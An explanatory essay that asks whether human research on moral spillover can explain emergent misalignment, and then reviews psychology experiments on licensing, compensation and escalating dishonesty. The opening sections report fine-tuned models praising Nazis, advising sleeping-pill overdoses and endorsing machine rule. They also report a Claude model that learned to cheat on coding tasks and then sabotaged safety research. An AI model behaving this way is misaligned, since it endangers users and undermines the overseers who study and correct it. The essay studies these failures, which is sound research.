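# Can research on human moral spillover explain why narrow training changes a language model's general character?

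## Emergent misalignment and the comparison with human wrongdoing

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears in a language model after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it also praised Nazis and recommended dangerous pastimes to bored users.

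Researchers still disagree about why narrow training can cause broader bad behaviour. One proposed explanation draws on the psychology of human wrongdoing. A person who does something wrong may come to see herself as a worse person, and may then behave worse in matters unrelated to the first act. On this view, narrow training changes how a model represents itself, which causes the rest of the bad behaviour. The model's answers do look like a change of character, but the explanation relies on human experiments, some of which other laboratories have failed to replicate, and on an analogy between people and neural networks that needs its own justification.

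### How a language model comes to have a character

Developers build a system like GPT-4o in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the network's internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a recipe or a villain's monologue, and has no consistent voice.

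Fine-tuning comes afterwards and applies much the same procedure to a far smaller set of examples, which shifts the weights a little towards whatever those examples have in common. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to spot signs of disease in scans. Companies also use fine-tuning, along with training on ratings of the model's answers, to produce the chatbots most people use, which answer politely and helpfully and refuse requests for bomb recipes.

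That assistant is one of many characters the same network can write as, which researchers call personas. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes personas as types of people that a model can start to act like because of the text in its training, some helpful and honest, others careless or misleading. Researchers call a model aligned when its conduct fits human values and intentions, and misaligned when it does not.

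### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the discovery by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe habits that they picked up in training but that the training examples never name. In one test, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned models on choices such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples never used the word "risk", yet the resulting model described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The group wanted another habit to test, and Owain Evans, the senior author, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he suggested insecure code, which was available in a dataset from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic.

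The group adapted that material into 6,000 examples. In each, a user who seems to be a novice asks for something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with code that an attacker could exploit. Nothing in the example warns the user or labels the code as insecure.

GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the training but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the Nature version of the paper. When the researchers asked the new model to rate its own alignment, it answered 40 out of 100, and Betley began to wonder whether something wider had gone wrong. His wife and co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused to give one.

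The researchers then asked the model harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, which historical figures to invite to dinner, how to make a quick buck, and what it would wish for. In some replies, the model recommended a large dose of sleeping pills, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, or said that machines should rule over people.

To measure this, the group sampled many answers and used a second language model to score them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring convention, which most later studies have kept. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. On eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model essentially never did.

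Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers chose the eight questions after the fact because they drew interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6%. Most answers were still the ordinary good ones, and the model that proposed Nazis as dinner guests on one run would propose Gandhi and Martin Luther King on the next.

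Evans told AXRP that he was sceptical at first, because heavy training on one task might simply have broken the model. The comparison runs are evidence against that. When the group kept almost the same requests but replaced the answers with secure code, misalignment stayed within one or two percentage points of zero. It also mostly disappeared in a run where the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect also differs from the familiar one in which fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. The group trained a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, and it seldom gave malicious answers to neutral questions, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

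The effect varied across other models. Quanta Magazine reports that the older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. The stronger GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers considerably more often than GPT-4o.

### How well the result has held up

By late 2026 many groups had produced emergent misalignment in many models and with many kinds of data, and insecure code had turned out to be one of the less reliable ways to produce it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result and then tried 12 open-weight models. With insecure code, only two became misaligned in both of two training runs, and those were the only instruction-trained models with more than 200 billion weights. With reckless medical advice, all 12 did. The medical result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the test questions were about harm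 and safety, which are closely related to bad advice about patients.

Rates of misalignment vary widely between experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Dickson on nine open models, where training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a share of more than 40% in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

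Emergent misalignment also occurs in newer models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports it in recent open models including Qwen3.5-27B, and Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 13 datasets. There are also examples closer to commercial practice. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks, in training that resembled the company's own, and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. He also says that Anthropic keeps internal models that answer even harmful requests, so that it can measure dangerous abilities, and that some of these turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which nobody had intended. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

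Two results are reasons to qualify the description of emergent misalignment as "broad". In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. A GPT-4o model whose training data was still 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When an added instruction told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The change in that model showed mainly in settings that resembled the training data.

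### Why the breadth is puzzling

The 6,000 examples contain nothing about Nazis, sleeping pills or rule by machines, and no instruction to behave badly in general. A model that wrote sloppy Python and otherwise stayed the same would fit them just as well. Evans's group also ran a small survey describing the experiment without its outcome, and the respondents did not predict what happened.

Evans (2025) offers a partial answer in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper came out. Training raises the probability of insecure code. A malicious assistant would write such code for an unsuspecting novice more often than a well-meaning one would, so each training step can raise that probability a little by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding requests would raise it just as much, but the dataset has no examples of good conduct on other subjects,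 so nothing in the training counteracts more general malice.

This explains why training permits a broad change, but not quite why training would favour one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans adds that someone who is malicious when writing Python but extremely good in every other way would have a very odd personality, one that pretraining text would not contain, and that a generally bad character is easier to arrive at. He says he does not consider this a full explanation.

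Another result suggests that the assistant character matters a good deal. Betley and colleagues ran the experiment on models that had only been pretrained. After training on insecure code, these models gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the chat format labelled their turns "Assistant", and under 6% of the time when the label was "User_2". After training on secure code, the rates were below 3% under either label.

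### The human parallel as a chain of two links

Psychologists use the term moral spillover for any effect of one moral or immoral act on later conduct. Take a bookkeeper who pads an expense claim. A month later she lies to a customer about a delivery date. The self-concept account of how the first act led to the second has two links:

1. The act changes her self-concept, meaning what she takes to be true of herself and above all of her moral character. She now thinks of herself as someone who cuts corners.
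2. The changed self-concept changes her later conduct. Someone who cuts corners has less reason to be straight with customers.

Both links have to hold, but the padded claim and the later lie don't by themselves show that they do. She may have lied later because nobody checked the claim and she learned that dishonesty goes unpunished, not because of how she saw herself. The second link could also have the opposite effect if she is ashamed of the claim and becomes scrupulous with customers to make up for it. Psychologists call this moral compensation. Emergent misalignment instead resembles what they call moral consistency, where bad acts lead to more bad acts.

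Applied to language models, the chain would be that narrow training changes a model's general conduct by changing what the model represents as true of itself. This can be called the self-concept hypothesis. It is a stronger claim than Evans's, because a network could become more malicious in general without any representation of its own malice contributing to the change.

### Reading the human evidence

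Testing the chain in people relies on the idea of a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Suppose experimenters get half their volunteers to tell a lie, ask everyone to rate their own honesty on a ten-point scale, and then have everyone play a dice game in which they can cheat for money. On average, the liars rate themselves 2 points lower than the others and take $1.50 more. Suppose also that, within each group, each point of lower self-rating goes with an extra $0.50 of cheating. The change in self-concept then accounts for 2 × $0.50 = $1.00 of the difference, and the remaining $0.50 has some other cause, so self-rated honesty is a partial mediator.

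The figure of $0.50 per point is the weakest part of the evidence. The experiment randomly assigned who told the lie but not how people rated themselves, so a third factor, such as a bad mood, may have caused both the low self-ratings and the extra cheating.

One study of this kind may count stolen dollars and another minutes of volunteering, so comparing them takes a common unit. Hedges' g provides one. It is the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation (roughly, how far individuals typically fall from their group's average), with a correction for small samples:

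g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and N is the total number of people. If two groups of 20 take $12 and $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $5, the raw figure is 0.40, which the correction reduces to 0.39. If the amounts follow a bell curve, the average member of the first group takes more money than about 65% of the second group.

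A meta-analysis averages such figures over many studies, and publication bias can badly distort the average. Journals prefer positive findings, and researchers often leave other findings unpublished. A study comparing two groups of 20 needs a g of about 0.63 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If the true g is 0.2, every study is that size, and journals print only significant results in the expected direction, then every published study overstates the effect at least threefold. So does their average, even if no one has made a mistake or faked anything.

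The selection of test questions can also affect the results. The same fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting answers, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

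## How an act might change a person's self-concept and later conduct

The bookkeeper knew what she was doing when she padded her expense claim, so it isn't obvious why she would learn anything about herself from it. Psychologists and economists have offered several accounts of how she might. Some imply that she becomes more likely to lie to the customer, while others imply that she becomes more honest with him than if she had never padded the claim.

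### Inferring character from conduct

According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in full in 1972, people know their own attitudes and traits less directly than they suppose. When the inner evidence is weak, they infer what they are like much as a stranger would, from their actions and the circumstances. Someone who has never thought about whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he eats it often.

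The circumstances matter because they can explain an act without reference to character. Bem applied this to a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who had students spend an hour on very dull tasks and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger attributed this to the discomfort of having said something one does not believe. Bem offered a simpler explanation, that the students judged themselves as an observer would. An observer would assume that a student paid $20 praised the tasks for the money, but that a student paid $1 may well have meant it. Psychologists call this discounting, which means that people infer less about a person from an act when there is a stronger outside reason for it.

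The theory predicts that a person's later conduct will resemble the earlier act. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on how one moral act affects the next and gives two possible reasons. People may act consistently to keep a stable picture of themselves, and they may also use their past behaviour as a rule of thumb when they are unsure what to do. Psychologists have mostly applied the theory to good acts, above all in "foot-in-the-door" studies, where people who agree to a small request, such as helping to promote a blood drive, become more likely to agree to a larger one, such as giving blood. The same reasoning predicts moral consistency in bad acts too, so the bookkeeper would become more likely to act badly again.

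Ferguson and colleagues take two restrictions from the earlier literature. The initial act has to require enough effort or sacrifice to count as evidence about the self, and the later act has to belong to the same domain. A person who recycles may come to see herself as an environmentalist, which could affect whether she cycles to work but not whether she steals. The second restriction makes it hard to explain emergent misalignment this way, because GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write faulty code and then also praised Nazis. Such a broad effect would require a broad conclusion about the self. The bookkeeper's expense fiddling could affect how she treats customers only if she concluded that she is dishonest, or a bad person in general, and not just that she fiddles her expenses. Bem's theory does not predict which conclusion she will draw.

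### A worked example of self-signalling

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec gave a related idea a mathematical form in work that began in 1997. They separated the reward that comes from an act's consequences from the reward that comes from what the act reveals about the person who chose it. Hunger is unpleasant, but a dieter who goes to bed hungry may take some pleasure in it as proof of willpower. In simplified form:

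total reward = direct reward + λ × (how good she expects her character to be, given the act)

λ stands for how much she cares about what she learns about herself. If she cares, she may engage in self-signalling, which means choosing an act partly because it would be good news about her character.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the news. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks that people come in two types. The dishonest type cheats at 80% of opportunities and the honest type at 20%. She starts out thinking there is a 0.1 probability that she is the dishonest type, so by her own estimate the chance that she will cheat at the next opportunity is

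0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Then she cheats. The probability that she is the dishonest type becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

and her estimate of the chance that she will cheat again rises to

0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38

Now suppose instead that her manager had told everyone to pad their claims and threatened to sack anyone who refused. Under that much pressure, dishonest people pad 90% of the time and honest people 80%. After she pads the claim, the probability that she is dishonest is

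(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Her belief barely moves, and her estimate of the chance that she will cheat once the pressure is off rises only from 0.26 to 0.27. The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two types' probabilities of the act, which was 4 to 1 when she acted freely and is 9 to 8 under threat. It would take about 12 acts under threat to shift her belief as far as one free act did. This is a numerical example of Bem's discounting. It looks at least superficially similar to the run in which Betley and colleagues had the user request insecure code for a security class and misalignment mostly disappeared.

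People may also discount a good act if they did it to feel that they are good. Someone who hands in a lost wallet in order to feel honest may take the act at face value, as evidence of her honesty, or may recognize her motive and give herself less credit. Bodner and Prelec allowed for both responses.

The figure of 0.38 needs some care. It is a forecast. A colleague who saw the padded claim and shared her assumptions would make the same forecast, and his making it would not affect her conduct at all. For the self-concept to cause anything, her belief has to enter into her later choices, and in Bodner and Prelec's model it does so through the reward for good news about herself. What deters her from cheating is the gap between what she would believe about herself if she cheated and what she would believe if she refused. With the same two types and no outside pressure, the gap depends on her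 record:

| Her record so far | Belief that she is dishonest | Belief if she cheats next | Belief if she refuses next | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused once | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No record | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Cheated once | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Cheated twice | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Cheated three times | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Cheated four times | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

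The deterrent nearly doubles after one act of cheating, because she is now quite unsure whether she is honest and her next choice will tell her a lot. That gives her more reason to behave well. After four acts of cheating, she is almost sure that she is dishonest. A fifth would tell her very little, so the deterrent is weaker than it was at the start. A single honest act also weakens it, since she could then cheat once and think no worse of herself than she did originally. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for worse behaviour after a good act.

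So the same model can produce compensation after one lapse and consistency after several in a row. The turning point depends on the chosen probabilities and on the assumption that every point of belief matters equally to her, so it need not come after exactly the second offence. Still, we can't infer the direction of spillover just from a change in her self-concept.

### Cheating without a change in self-concept

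In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a theory in which a person's self-concept mostly stays the same. People want the money but also want to keep believing they are honest, and they can have both if they cheat only a little. How much they can cheat and still believe this depends partly on how easily they can describe the act as something other than cheating. The bookkeeper will find it easier to round up a taxi fare by five dollars than to take five dollars from the petty cash. How much she can cheat also depends on whether she has her moral standards in mind at the time. However, FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt by 19 laboratories to replicate the experiment in which a moral reminder had reduced cheating.

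An excuse such as "everyone rounds up" brings the two types' probabilities in the calculation above closer together, as the manager's threat did, except that the bookkeeper supplies the excuse herself. The theory therefore predicts modest dishonesty, limited by her self-concept, that can continue for years without changing how she sees herself. Without that change, her self-concept gives the wrongdoing no route to spread. The theory is much less informative about someone who has cheated so much that the excuses no longer work.

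### Moral credits and moral credentials

The psychologist Mordecai Nisan suggested that people keep a running moral balance of their good and bad acts over some recent period. They compare this balance with a personal standard and will not let themselves fall below it. In his account, only a person well above the standard can lapse without feeling that they have left the moral community. Nisan contrasted this with the view that people always aim at ideal conduct, and with the "slippery slope" view that one lapse leads to the next.

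Later psychologists call the mechanism moral credits. As Ferguson and colleagues describe it, a good act raises a person's moral self-image, her sense of how moral she is. If the image rises above the level at which she feels comfortably moral, she can do something bad and still feel all right about herself. A bad act lowers the image, so the bookkeeper, now below her comfortable level, needs to do something good to raise it again. She might be scrupulous with the customer, but a gift to charity could serve as well, because a good deed in one domain can offset a bad one in another. The exception is a blatant wrong in the same domain as the good deed, which would look hypocritical. For example, a man who has just given a speech against bribery will find it hard to take a bribe.

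Moral credentials work differently. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) proposes that past conduct changes how a person interprets the next act. Princeton students first judged whether demeaning statements about women were right or wrong. Some saw statements about "most women", which were easy to reject, and others saw statements about "some women". The students then judged whether a man or a woman would better suit a sales job in the cement trade. Preferring a man could reflect sexism or an opinion about building sites, and a student who had just rejected several sexist statements had grounds for the innocent interpretation. The men who had seen the "most women" version leaned further towards a man, though a 2024 replication listed in FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* found no consistent effect of this kind.

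A person drawing on credits knows that the next act is wrong but feels that her earlier good acts entitle her to do it, whereas a person relying on credentials no longer sees the act as wrong. Credentials should therefore help only with ambiguous acts in the same domain. For example, having shown that she is not sexist would not excuse theft.

Monin and Miller's theory is about people with a record of good behavior. The natural extension is that a person with a bad record loses the benefit of the doubt and has to be more careful with anything ambiguous. This fits a 1973 study they describe, in which Donald Dutton and Robert Lake gave students who considered themselves unprejudiced false readings of their bodily arousal, which suggested that pictures of interracial couples disturbed them. On the way out, these students gave more money to a Black panhandler than students who had not received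 the false readings. They had done nothing wrong, but the threat to their self-concept was apparently enough to make them try to repair it.

### Why the same change can lead to repair or to more wrongdoing

Self-perception theory and moral credits both predict that the padded claim lowers the bookkeeper's opinion of herself, but they differ on how that opinion affects her later conduct. In self-perception theory, she acts on it as she would on any other belief about what she is like. Under moral credits, a low opinion of herself leads her to do whatever will raise it. Evidence that people think worse of themselves after a wrong act therefore supports both theories equally, and only their later conduct can distinguish between the two.

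Ordinary people seem to hold both views. In the two studies in Nisan and Gabriel Horenczyk's *Moral balance* (1990), participants judged an unworthy act less severely when the person had recently behaved well, as the idea of a balance implies. But they also thought that someone who had recently behaved badly was more likely to choose wrongly again and would feel less guilty about it.

In *When virtue leads to villainy* (2015), Effron and Conway suggest that a good act is most likely to lead to licensing when people take it to show that they are not immoral, but not that morality is central to who they are. Ferguson and colleagues give a more detailed version. Consistency should follow when people think about their values or their commitment to a long-term goal, and when the act required some sacrifice. Licensing should follow when they think about the deed itself or the progress it represents,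 when it required little sacrifice, or when they are too mentally drained to reflect. A blood donor who thinks "that's my good deed for the week" has a licence to help less afterwards, while one who thinks "I'm someone who helps strangers" has a reason to help again. A review by Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), makes much the same distinction between abstract thoughts about one's values and concrete thoughts about what one has done. Effron and Conway's proposal requires only that something bring to mind an identity the person already has, whereas Bem's theory requires the person to infer an identity from the act.

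Their proposal covers only good acts and is hard to extend to bad ones. Conway and Johanna Peetz had asked people to recall moral or immoral acts. They reported compensation after recent acts, which people remember concretely, and consistency after distant ones, which people remember more abstractly. A later team that repeated part of this work got the opposite result for recent good acts. If Conway and Peetz's pattern holds, a bookkeeper who dwells on the claim form will make amends, and one who dwells on her character will keep cheating. But a bookkeeper who dwells on her character may think either "I'm a cheat" or "I'm an honest person and this isn't like me", and the second thought is a strong motive to make amends. A good act does not raise this problem because it fits the identity she values.

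Experimenters also can't easily tell in advance which kind of thought a task will produce. Ferguson and colleagues point to three experiments in which people wrote about their own moral traits. One team found less generosity afterwards, another found more, and a third, trying to replicate the first, found no difference.

### Mechanisms that bypass the self-concept

Guilt is the competing explanation most similar to moral credits, because it also predicts that people will try to make up for a bad act. The bookkeeper feels bad about the claim, and a good deed relieves the feeling. She can regret the claim without thinking any worse of her character.

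Emotional habituation makes further wrongdoing more likely, and it can do so without changing a person's opinion of herself. An employee's heart races when she pads her first expense claim but not her tenth, so she has lost one of the things that held her back. If her discomfort fades for dishonesty in general and not just for expense claims, she will also find it easier to lie to a customer.

Concern for her reputation could make her later conduct better or worse. If her colleagues suspect her, she may behave well for a while to win back their trust, but if they have already given up on her, she has less to lose by behaving badly. Some experimenters try to rule out this concern by having apparently unrelated people present the two tasks. Monin and Miller reported that credentials had their effect even when the audience for the second task did not know about the first. If that result holds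 up, concern for reputation was not the whole explanation.

She may also have just learned that cheating gets rewarded. If so, she would be more dishonest wherever the rewards and checks seem similar. For example, she would probably lie about a delivery date to a customer who can't verify it.

Comparing forced acts with free ones helps to separate some of these mechanisms. If the manager forces her to pad a claim, self-signalling predicts almost no change in her later conduct, because the act gives her so little evidence about her own character. Learning predicts about as much change as if she had padded it freely, provided that the money arrives and nobody checks. Habituation's prediction is less clear, since a forced act may have caused less discomfort for her to get used to. She would probably also feel less guilt. Weaker spillover after forced acts would therefore count against learning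 as the full explanation, but an experimenter would need more evidence to distinguish a changed self-concept from guilt.

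## What people do after a bad act or a good one

To study how a bad act affects later behavior, psychologists decide at random who commits it. Bookkeepers who pad their expense claims, for example, are probably less honest with customers anyway, so comparing them with bookkeepers who don't would not reveal much. In the experiments, psychologists get some volunteers to do something bad, or to recall or imagine doing it, and give the others a neutral task. A few minutes later, everyone gets a chance to do something else, such as give to charity or cheat in a game.

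Ferguson and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in two meta-analyses, one for bad first acts and one for good ones. They excluded studies that compared a good act only with a bad one, because a difference between those groups could be due to either act. They also excluded studies that measured the second act in a later session, so the effects they averaged may last only minutes.

The table gives the main averages. A positive number means people switched, from bad to good or from good to bad, and a negative number means they did more of the same. The brackets show a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the studies have not established an effect in either direction.

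| First act | Second act | Comparisons | Average g | Name of the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Good, such as giving to charity | 113 | 0.27 (0.18 to 0.37) | Moral compensation |
| Bad | Bad, such as cheating | 18 | −0.02 (−0.28 to 0.24) | None established |
| Good | Bad | 67 | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.33) | Moral licensing |
| Good | Good, in foot-in-the-door studies | 37 | −0.44 (−0.59 to −0.29) | Moral consistency |
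| Good | Good, in other studies | 109 | 0.03 | None established |

### After a bad act

Across 132 comparisons with 14,443 participants, people who had done something bad then behaved slightly better than people who hadn't, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who had done wrong then behaved better than about 59% of the people who hadn't. Ferguson and colleagues split the studies in several ways, for example by whether people had performed the bad act or only recalled it, and by whether the two acts belonged to the same domain. Bad acts didn't reliably lead to more bad acts in any of these subgroups.

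In a typical study from 1969, Carlsmith and Gross led some participants to believe they were giving another person painful electric shocks. These participants were later more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign than participants who didn't think they had hurt anyone. The campaign did nothing for the supposed victim, so they weren't simply repairing the harm.

Many of the "bad acts" in the meta-analysis are much milder than that. Some come from "door-in-the-face" studies, where a researcher makes a request so large that people refuse it and then makes a smaller one. People who refuse the large request agree to the smaller one more often than people who hear only the smaller one. Ferguson and colleagues count the refusal as a failure to help, but the result may have little to do with morality. People may feel they should return the researcher's apparent concession, and the second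 request also looks small next to the first.

Leaving out the failures to help would hardly change the average, though. It was 0.25 in the 64 comparisons where people did something harmful and 0.27 in the 43 where they failed to do something good. This fits poorly with the theory of moral credits, which implies that people have more to make up for after a worse act. But the test is crude, since refusing to give blood may trouble one person more than a small lie troubles another.

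Publication bias raises a bigger doubt. Ferguson and colleagues used two methods to correct for it. One, PET-PEESE, relies on the fact that publication bias inflates the results of small studies more than those of big ones. It fits a line through the results and extends it to an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error. For bad acts, the line predicts a g of about 0.21 in a study of 72 people, about zero in a study of 1,000, and −0.08 in the imaginary study, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.14.

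The other method, a selection model, estimates how much more likely significant results are to reach the meta-analysis, then calculates the true average that would have produced the published results. That average is 0.10, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.22. By either method, then, compensation may not exist.

Both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and their results vary a lot, as they do here. Ferguson and colleagues advise against treating the corrected figures as the true ones, but take them as evidence that 0.23 is too high. Only 5 of the 132 comparisons for bad acts came from unpublished work, compared with 58 of the 217 for good acts. If researchers have left disappointing results about bad acts unpublished, most of those results are missing from these comparisons.

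One large experiment changed how people described themselves without having them do anything wrong. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) asked 940 Americans online to write a story about themselves using a list of positive, negative or neutral words, and then asked how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to charity. Participants given negative words offered more than those given neutral ones, which is compensation. However, the words made no difference to how often participants said they would run costly pollution filters if they managed a factory. They also had no effect in two smaller laboratory studies by the same team. Pooling all three studies with the two original ones gives an average compensation effect of only 0.04.

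There was no sign that people act greedily after describing themselves as greedy, though one might expect them to. But the procedure was a weak way to change self-concept, because about 44% of the online participants either wrote about someone else or used the words to deny having the traits. When Blanken and colleagues looked only at stories that people had written about themselves, the negative words were still associated with larger donations.

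### The thin evidence on whether bad acts lead to bad acts

The human result most relevant to emergent misalignment would be that people commit more bad acts after an earlier one. Only 18 of the 132 comparisons tested for this. The median size of those 18 was about 72 people, and the largest had 220. Together they had roughly 1,400 participants, fewer than half as many as the largest single study of good acts.

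Studies this small can easily miss a real effect. With 72 people in two equal groups, an observed g must be at least about 0.47 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, a study will find a significant result about one time in seven.

Combining the studies narrows the uncertainty, but the interval for the average effect still runs from −0.28 to 0.24. At the negative end, bad acts would increase further bad acts by about as much as they are supposed to increase good ones. Nobody has therefore established moral consistency after bad acts, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

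An average near zero can also result from real effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effects behind these 18 comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.44, which is large compared with the average of −0.02. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one experiment in six has a true consistency effect stronger than 0.46, and about as many have a compensation effect of similar strength. The estimate of the standard deviation is rough because there are so few studies.

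In 2013, Cornelissen and colleagues reported experiments in which recalling a bad act could make people behave either worse or better, depending on how they thought about it. Some participants recalled something unethical they had done, and others recalled something neutral. Those asked to think about their unethical act abstractly, in terms of moral values, then gave away less money in a dictator game, where one person decides how to split a sum with another, and were more likely to cheat than the neutral group. Those asked to think concretely about the act's immediate consequences behaved better than the neutral group.

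This is the best human example of what the self-concept hypothesis requires. Thinking about values seems more likely than thinking about consequences to lead someone from "I did that" to "I'm a person who does that". The cheating wasn't closely related to what each person had recalled, so the effect also crossed domains for at least some of them. Henderson and Burgoon found something similar with refusals in the same year. When asked to help with a blood donation campaign, people prompted to think abstractly were more likely to turn down a series of requests than people prompted to think concretely.

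The wider set of studies doesn't support this. Ferguson and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether the first task drew attention to the person's identity and values or only to the act. If thinking about identity generally turned compensation into consistency, the average effect in the first group should be negative. It was 0.18 across 36 comparisons, compared with 0.24 across 91 in the second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these studies measured good second acts, so they don't directly contradict the finding about cheating, but they make it unlikely that abstract thought reliably has this effect.

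Other experimenters have induced real cheating and found no spillover. Ploner and Regner, for example, found that participants were no more or less generous after cheating.

### Growing dishonesty within one task

Dishonesty can grow when people face the same temptation repeatedly. *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) discusses earlier experiments on this and adds several new ones.

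In one of the earlier experiments, from 2016, researchers at University College London and Duke University showed people pictures of glass jars that held between £15 and £35 in pennies. Each participant advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money a jar held. The participant believed the partner had a worse view and would rely on the advice. In one version, if the partner overestimated, the participant earned more and the partner earned less. The participant believed the partner didn't know this.

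In another version, accurate advice was best for both the participant and the person they advised. This let the researchers estimate how much money each participant thought was in each jar, so they could measure lies in pounds without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess.

Among the 55 people in the analysis, lies at the partner's expense averaged about £7 and grew over 60 rounds. Lies also grew when both players stood to gain. When lying would have cost the participants money, they gave roughly honest advice throughout.

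A second experiment with 25 people separated the two players' interests more cleanly. Participants' lies grew when only they could gain. They still lied when only their partner could gain, but those lies did not grow reliably. Repetition alone was apparently not enough to make lies grow, and tiredness or a habit of guessing high would have affected both conditions.

The participants never learned how much money their lies had earned. They knew that their pay would depend on a single round drawn at random, so their winnings did not add up from round to round. This makes it harder to explain the growth in their dishonesty as a result of learning that cheating pays. They may still have learned that nothing happened to them when they lied.

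For 25 of the 55 participants, the researchers also recorded activity in brain regions that other studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. Over the rounds, this activity fell relative to the size of the lie. When it fell more sharply from one round to the next, the person tended to increase the lie by more in the following round. The researchers suggest that the lies grew because of emotional habituation, which can happen without a change in self-concept.

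The suggestion is plausible, but the brain data support it only weakly. The amygdala responds to many things besides guilt or discomfort, and the researchers urge caution about inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region. The sample was small, and the two main results had p-values of 0.027 and 0.021, not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2016 experiment. Reeck and Ariely report a related pattern, but Ariely was also an author of that experiment. In their pilot study, 36 students judged whether more dots lay to the left or right of a diagonal line. During the second set of 100 trials, the students earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. When more dots were on the left, they answered "right" 9% of the time without pay and 51% of the time under this pay scheme.

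By the end, 19 of the 36 students were giving the better-paid answer every time. Reeck and Ariely call this continuous cheating and define it as an unbroken run through the last tenth of the trials on which lying paid, which is only about five trials. Someone who always had an 80% chance of lying on each trial would meet that definition up to a third of the time without having changed. But chance is unlikely to explain the longest runs, and the average run started at about the 41st trial. The students also answered faster once they were cheating continuously, perhaps because they had stopped considering each case, although practice would have made them faster too.

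Welsh and colleagues found in 2015 that people cheated more when the reward for cheating rose gradually than when it jumped to the same level. A gradual rise also led people to make more excuses for themselves. Mazar, Amir and Ariely's theory implies that people can make such excuses and cheat more without any change in self-concept.

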